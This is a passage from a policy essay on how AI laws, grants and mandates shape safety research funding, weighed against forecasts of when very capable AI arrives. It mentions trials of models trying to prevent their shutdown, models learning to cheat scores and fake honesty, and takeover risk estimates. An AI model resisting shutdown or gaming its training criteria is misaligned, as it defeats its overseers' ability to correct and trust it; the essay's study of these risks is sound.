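Even so, the rule built on earlier work. Engineers had been developing catalytic converters for cars since the 1950s. Regulators also postponed the original limits, applied weaker ones in the meantime, and brought the strictest standards into effect only around 1980. The American biofuel law likewise worked much better for the ethanol that firms already knew how to make.

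Regulators can measure a car's emissions at the exhaust pipe. AI regulators have no comparable way to measure the chance that a future model will escape human control, although they can count harmful replies in a test.

### What AI law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office can now also inspect premises and obtain access to systems and records. On paper, the office therefore has real power to check compliance. The evidence it sees will mostly be evaluations, such as attempts to make a model help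 with a cyberattack, so the law creates demand for people who design them.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems could create demand for stronger evidence. They cover uses such as recruitment, credit, policing and medical devices, and require a developer to show suitable accuracy, robustness and security. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A firm that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

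Those standards were late, which was one reason European legislators postponed the high-risk rules, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, firms will have a duty without an agreed way to show that they have met it. Developers also have a reason to release products before the deadline, because the duty won't apply to those products unless their design changes significantly.

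Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only buy Brussels time. The delay directly harms research, because a start-up that planned to sell proofs of robustness to makers of high-risk systems must now wait at least 16 months longer before the law compels those customers to care about robustness.

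American states have concentrated on the companies that build the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the state verifies what they report. Defenders of this approach argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to prescribe good methods, and that the law will at least produce evidence for better rules later. But it also lets each company largely choose its own standard of evidence, and a company has little reason to choose one that its existing tests cannot meet.

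New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing. The subjects their frameworks must cover include third-party evaluation, security and incident response. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and send the state quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. These requirements reward research on detecting incidents and estimating risks. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For the smallest company covered by the main duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so it would not spend $5 million on research just to avoid the fine.

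An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from the start of 2027. In California, two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, will make auditors register with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration was originally set for January 2029, but the governor has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, although an audit may reduce a company's legal liability if its system does harm. A third new law does require child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

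The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a national approach that relies more on self-regulation than on government oversight. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a much stricter bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before companies could release them. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

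| Law | Evidence it requires | Research it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk assessments for the most capable models | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Proof of compliance, usually through harmonised standards | Tests of accuracy and robustness |
| California SB 53 | The company's own published framework, incident reports | Whatever methods the company chose |
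| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A framework, quarterly risk assessments, rapid incident reports | Risk estimates and monitoring |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Independent compliance audits | Ways of auditing AI companies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government tests before release | Adversarial testing |

None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate or requires a machine-checked proof, so they all count as loose requirements in the testing arithmetic. They create steady work for people who test and monitor models, which is valuable for safety but was already among the better-funded kinds of safety research. They add little to formal verification's existing market in ordinary software and do almost nothing for agent foundations.

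### Paper compliance

Critics of mandates can point to the Orange Book and predict that AI companies will hire people to write documents for inspectors. The California laws on auditors allow this because they define an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company with a weak safety framework could follow it, pass the audit and still sell an unsafe model.

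CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry should not "grade its own homework". Independent audits are an improvement, but the company still sets much of the standard it is audited against. If auditors also judged whether the company's framework was good enough, they would create more demand for research, because the company would need to defend its methods to an outside expert.

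There are few such experts. Singer and colleagues say that California will have to strengthen its network of evaluators. Government and AI companies compete for the same people. For example, of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. New York has started a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' frameworks. The centre could become a skilled checker if it can hire people whom the companies also want.

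Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that compliance-based schemes give nobody much incentive to learn whether the approved methods work. For example, they said, formal methods had been used for decades, but nobody was systematically recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Incident reports could fill that gap for AI. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's new AI office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it hears about and recommend changes to the law. If the office also recorded which safety methods each company had used, researchers could start to compare methods by their results.

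### Rules that favour the methods already in use

Regulation may also protect established methods. The people best placed to write a technical standard work for companies that already have products, and they will tend to specify the methods they already know. If a European standard for robustness listed five kinds of test, a firm with a proof that made three of them unnecessary might still have to run all five, and the proof would then only add to its costs.

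This is likely to happen with AI, because tests and human ratings are the established methods and most of the available experts have used nothing else. The best remedy is to specify the required result and leave the method open, as the car emission rule did. Where nobody can measure the result, the second-best solution is for regulators to follow DO-333 and state in advance what a different kind of evidence must show before they will accept it in place of the usual tests. A funder could pay for the technical work behind such a document at little expense. The document would help people verify specific components, such as the software that stops an agent from spending more than its limit.

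### Standards nobody can meet

A very strict rule would not necessarily solve these problems, even though companies with billions at stake would fund almost anything that might satisfy it. For example, a law could ban every general-purpose assistant unless its developer proved that it had less than a one in a billion chance per task of doing serious harm. No developer could comply, because nobody has specified serious harm precisely enough to prove anything about it.

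Governments in this position usually either relax the number, as American regulators did with biofuels, or keep it and accept weaker evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini say happened with aircraft. Requirements can even become stricter without any improvement in the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that British engineers needed a failure probability of one in 10 million for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and that a reactor proposed about twenty years later needed one in a billion.

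A government could keep the product off the market. Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome this, since it would effectively pause development. It would also create enormous demand for research on specifications. But legislators would have to resist pressure from both the companies and the millions of people who already use their assistants. ARIA did not propose a ban, and it still set aside its hope for agreement on gatekeepers.

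When nobody can demonstrate that a system has a very low failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini preferred that a government either refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk, at least at first. For AI, a regulator could set strict limits only where engineers can already write the specification, for example for software that confines an agent, or for a laboratory machine that must not make certain pathogens. This would create real demand for proof, but only for a narrow set of products.

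### Could a mandate reach agent foundations?

The California governor's order of September 2026 raises the possibility of a kill switch that the government would verify, which is the closest current policy comes to agent foundations. The kill switch relates to corrigibility, a central problem in that field, but a company could probably satisfy an inspector by showing that its staff can cut the power to its servers, which requires no theory of agents.

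A better rule would also require evidence that the model does not try to prevent the shutdown. Companies would then pay for shutdown trials like those of Biyani and colleagues, whose study ran 63,000. If a model got through that many without a failure, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 21,000 such situations. The claim would not cover a more capable model that learned of the shutdown a week in advance and had the means to stop it.

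Companies would need theory only if the regulator required a reason to believe that results from current models will hold for later ones. A company might then fund researchers who could derive a prediction from a theory of corrigibility and test it on the next generation of models. But the regulator would first need to know what counts as a convincing theory, and agent foundations has not produced one that most experts accept. A corrigibility mandate would therefore probably help theorists most after they had solved the hardest part of their problem. The vaccine policies that Finkelstein studied similarly had no detectable effect on early research.

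Governments could help sooner by charging companies a fee to fund research. The RAISE Act already requires large developers to pay assessments to the state. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $500 million in revenue would raise $500,000 a year, more than Kosoy's two-person group spends. The research would not need to help any company comply with regulations. Because the money would be given as grants, officials would have to choose which theorists to fund, and they would face the same shortage of expert judgement as private grant-makers.

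## Whether a substitute can act in time

The argument's last premise is that nothing will supply what firms supplied to neural networks "soon enough". Whether that is true depends partly on how long a substitute takes and when very capable AI arrives. A government that taxed AI companies to support a few theorists, for example, would first have to pass a law and collect the money, and the theorists would then need years to finish their work. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by decades.

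### Three durations

The lead time of the instrument runs from the decision to offer a grant, prize, purchase commitment or mandate until researchers have money or a good reason to expect it. The lead time of the research runs from then until developers can use the result. Call these $L_i$ and $L_r$, and let $T$ be the time left until alignment methods must work. An agenda helps only if

$$L_i + L_r < T$$

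The two lead times add up only if the research starts after the instrument is in place. A funder can pay for research while legislators are still drafting a mandate, in which case the total delay is the longer of the two.

People mean different things by the deadline. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord put it at the arrival of AI capable of taking over the world. The real deadline may be earlier, because once AI systems do most AI research, a flaw in one system's goals could pass to the successors it helps shape. Developers also need an alignment method before they train the dangerous system, which shortens the time available by some months.

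### A worked example

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the deadline falls within three years, a 35% chance that it falls between three and ten years from now, and a 25% chance that it falls later. The funder can support a project that takes three years or one that takes ten, and either could start today.

| When the deadline falls | Odds | Three-year project | Ten-year project |
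|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 40% | Too late | Too late |
| Between 3 and 10 years | 35% | In time | Too late |
| After 10 years | 25% | In time | In time |
| Chance of finishing in time | | 60% | 25% |

If the projects cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the slower one has to be worth 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times as much as the faster one to be an equally good choice. A theory could easily be worth that much more than a better score on today's tests if it still held for systems far more capable than people. But if the slower project is only half as likely to succeed, it has to be worth 4.8 times as much.

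The time it takes to set up the instrument lowers these chances. Suppose the 35% is spread evenly over the seven years, so that each year of delay in that period lowers the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points. If a purchase commitment takes three years to set up and the research waits for it, the three-year project finishes in year six and its chance of being in time falls from 60% to 45%.

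If AI labour cut the ten-year project to three years, its chance of finishing in time would rise from 25% to 60%, and it would no longer need to be worth more than the fast project. Free provers alone might make agent foundations research about twice as fast, which would cut the project to five years and give it a 50% chance. The help may also come late. If AI systems contributed nothing for the first two years and then made the work about 3.3 times as fast, the project would take 4.4 years and have a 53% chance.

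This assumes the deadline stays the same, but the same AI labour would probably speed up AI development too. If the funder changed the odds to 60%, 25% and 15% to reflect this, the shortened project would have only a 40% chance of finishing in time, which is still better than 15% without any help.

### How long the instruments take

The cases from medicine, energy, defence and AI funding give a rough idea of the instruments' lead times.

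| Instrument | Case | How long it took | What existed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Coefficient Giving's grants to Tsimerman and Resolution | 12 days and six weeks to approve | Experienced people with a plan |
| Prize | DARPA's desert races | About 19 months from a race nobody finished to one that five vehicles finished | University research since the 1980s |
| Purchase commitment | Pneumococcal vaccine | Three years to the first supply agreements, nine until 60 countries used the vaccine | Vaccines in late-stage trials |
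| Purchase commitment | Frontier's carbon removal | After more than four years, 5% of the contracted tons delivered | About a dozen young companies |
| Procurement | Integrated circuits | Six years from the government buying all of them to other customers buying most | A working invention |
| Mandate | American car emission limits | Five years until most new cars had catalytic converters, about ten until the strictest limits applied | Converters in development since the 1950s |
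| Other policies that raised demand | Vaccines against six diseases | About one year to more clinical trials, at least seven to more approved vaccines | Candidates that firms had shelved |

Grants are the quickest by far, at least for people the funder already trusts. The prizes, commitments, purchases and mandates worked on technologies that were already partly developed, so their lead times are a poor guide for a field that hasn't yet settled its definitions. The mandate that brought catalytic converters into cars took five years, and it would have taken much longer if engineers hadn't already understood catalysts.

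A government would probably act faster just after an AI disaster than these precedents suggest, but its urgency would do much less to speed up research that depends on a few people having good ideas. A purchase commitment for verified software that confines an AI agent could plausibly produce results within about three years. Only grants and free tools act quickly enough to leave most of the available time for research on a theory of corrigibility.

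### Signs that the deadline is near

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year and would pass 2,000 hours, about one working year, in less than two years.

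The trend itself seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but because they double so quickly, that error would shift a forecast by only about four months. The true doubling time might still differ if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

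The trend's implications are less clear for research without checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble agent foundations more than coding does, so progress in coding may bring the deadline closer without shortening the theorists' work nearly as much.

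Results from ordinary work in companies are also less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a time horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would delay any given milestone by about 11 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

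METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic produced the evidence that changed most minds in November. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three models more capable than any on public release, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

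The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

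Such a large revision in three months shows how much these forecasts depend on the latest evidence. The group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied, and the forecasters could not say with confidence why it was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

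Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center, gave a similar warning in three lectures in November. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one citizen against the American military. He thinks the chance would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

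Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within 12 months, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The two figures are compatible, since a system could be able to take over and not do it. Christiano stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a reliable model or a set of similar past events to count. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

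### Forecasters who expect longer

Ord's March 2026 forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years. He still gave 2038 in July, before METR's work at Anthropic. He thinks a single date is a poor summary of anyone's view. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

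A much larger group of researchers expects a longer wait. In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 1,580 people who had presented or published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers to such similar questions differ by 56 years.

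The survey is weak evidence against an early deadline. It had a 10% response rate, probably included too few people from the leading companies, and collected its answers in December 2024, before nearly all the progress that alarmed Christiano. The 2042 date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world affairs, had underestimated recent progress the most. Todd also found that what company leaders predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

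The choice of forecast changes how much more valuable slow research has to be. Ord's range implies about a 90% chance that the deadline is more than three years away, and his median implies a better than even chance that it is more than ten. The last row gives invented odds for someone much more worried, who puts 80% on the deadline falling in the next three years, 15% on the seven years after that and 5% on later dates.

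| Forecast | Three-year project in time | Ten-year project in time | How much more the slow project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | About 90% | Over 50% | Less than 1.8 times |
| The worked example | 60% | 25% | 2.4 times |
| A much earlier deadline | 20% | 5% | 4 times |

Someone who accepts the last row has a strong reason to avoid ten-year projects. They should also doubt most ordinary research plans, because even the three-year project would be too late four times out of five.

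### Dropping slow agendas

MIRI drew this conclusion about its own agent foundations team. David Dalrymple reached a milder version of it when he changed course at Safeguarded AI. He told ARIA that with less time before AI changes society, "we need to make an impact sooner". His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that now sends its signals over the internet.

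This position accounts for the other work researchers could be doing. A mathematician who spends 2027 looking for better definitions could instead test the models that companies are about to release. If a disaster comes in 2029, the tests might have helped, while the unfinished theory almost certainly would not have.

Many people may drop slow work at once, each treating an early deadline as settled. Ord tells Wiblin that this is the real mistake, and he rejects general advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity, because he thought very capable AI might arrive too soon. He later estimated that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within that time was only one in five.

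One book that came out in time is weak evidence, but the calculation applies to research too. Quick work is also becoming less neglected. OpenAI recorded 77% more staff time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, so one more person may add less to that work than to a field with only a few researchers.

### Funding research for a late deadline

Ord wants different people to specialise in work suited to different deadlines. Slow projects can have very large effects if there is enough time, because a field that trains people keeps growing. About ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord's list of work that may produce results only after several years includes foundational research, doctorates and training promising students. Together, these would sustain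 research on agent foundations.

A late deadline also favours research that doesn't depend on today's technology. Ord points out that neither large language models nor the type of network they use existed nine years before he wrote. A method for today's chatbots may be useless on the systems of 2035, while a correct theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves would still be true, although the new systems might not meet its assumptions.

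But if the deadline is late, cheap and capable AI labour may be available for years before it. Suppose a result would take theorists five years today but would take AI agents a month in 2034. A funder who waits loses very little if the deadline is 2040. Money spent now would then do more good if it were aimed at the next three years, when fewer safeguards exist. Ord partly agrees. He thinks society should give early deadlines somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies, though he suspects that people already working on AI risk may give them too much.

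The objection is strongest for proofs, which AI already produces well, and weakest for training people who can judge them. Ord notes that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses the understanding that comes from doing it. If theorists stopped working until AI could take over, few people might be left who could judge its answers.

### Theory as a guide for AI researchers

Some slow research might be useful because AI labour is coming. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Patel summarises his view as a hope that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving AI. People would then have to explain what they wanted and recognise it when they got it. Ord similarly argues that AI can prove a precise mathematical statement, but that nobody knew how to ask the questions information theory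 answers before Claude Shannon invented it.

Suppose the ten-year project needs three years for finding the right definitions and seven for proofs and experiments. If AI soon cuts the seven years to a few months, people who start on the definitions now will finish in little more than three years. If they wait two years for better AI and still have to do the definitions themselves, they will finish in about five. In the worked example, waiting is worse by about ten percentage points.

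Christiano comes close to this position. Wiblin describes the Alignment Research Center's work as a "theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods fail completely. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. People would find it hard to trust a reviewer that only says "this looks safe", and could more easily check one that has to prove a statement they chose in advance.

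However, a bad criterion could be worse than none. Christiano argues that training already produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Such models could learn to score well on a theorist's definition of honesty without being honest. A safe definition would have to be impossible to meet dishonestly. Finding one may be most of the alignment problem, and ten years of agent foundations research have not produced one.

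A partial theory could still help people reject bad answers. If an AI researcher proposed a single reward function that supposedly guaranteed corrigibility, as Nayebi defines it, in every environment, a reviewer would know from Nayebi's theorem that the proposal contained a mistake. Results like this are less ambitious than a full theory, and a small group could finish some of them within three years.

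### Slowing AI development

A longer deadline would help every agenda. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Ord tells Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium ends only if society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. MIRI also favours an international halt.

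In the worked example, a three-year delay would make the three-year project certain to finish in time and raise the ten-year project's chance from 25% to 40%. The delay would have to last seven years to give the ten-year project the 60% chance that the three-year project has today. A short pause therefore mainly helps research that is nearly finished.

Theft might defeat even a short pause. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's fear that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed its release, someone would steal the systems or the techniques for building them, which is one reason Christiano wants to stop before such systems exist. Ord adds that chips could pile up during a moratorium and leave many developers just below the moratorium's limit, ready to race once it ended. He suggests restricting the few companies that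 make essential chip-making equipment, and thinks a ban might become easier to maintain as people got used to it.

An international agreement also takes time to prepare. Governments would need a way to check that nobody was cheating, and Ord thinks people give up on finding one too quickly. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, they sawed aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He says people arrive at such ideas only after long thought about a problem, and only once politics has shifted enough to make them acceptable.

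Stopping algorithmic progress would also stop some of the improvement in AI labour. In the worked example, the ten-year project has a 40% chance of finishing in time with a three-year delay and no help from AI. It would have the same chance without a delay if AI labour cut the project to three years but also brought the deadline closer. With the delay, the three-year project would be certain to finish in time.
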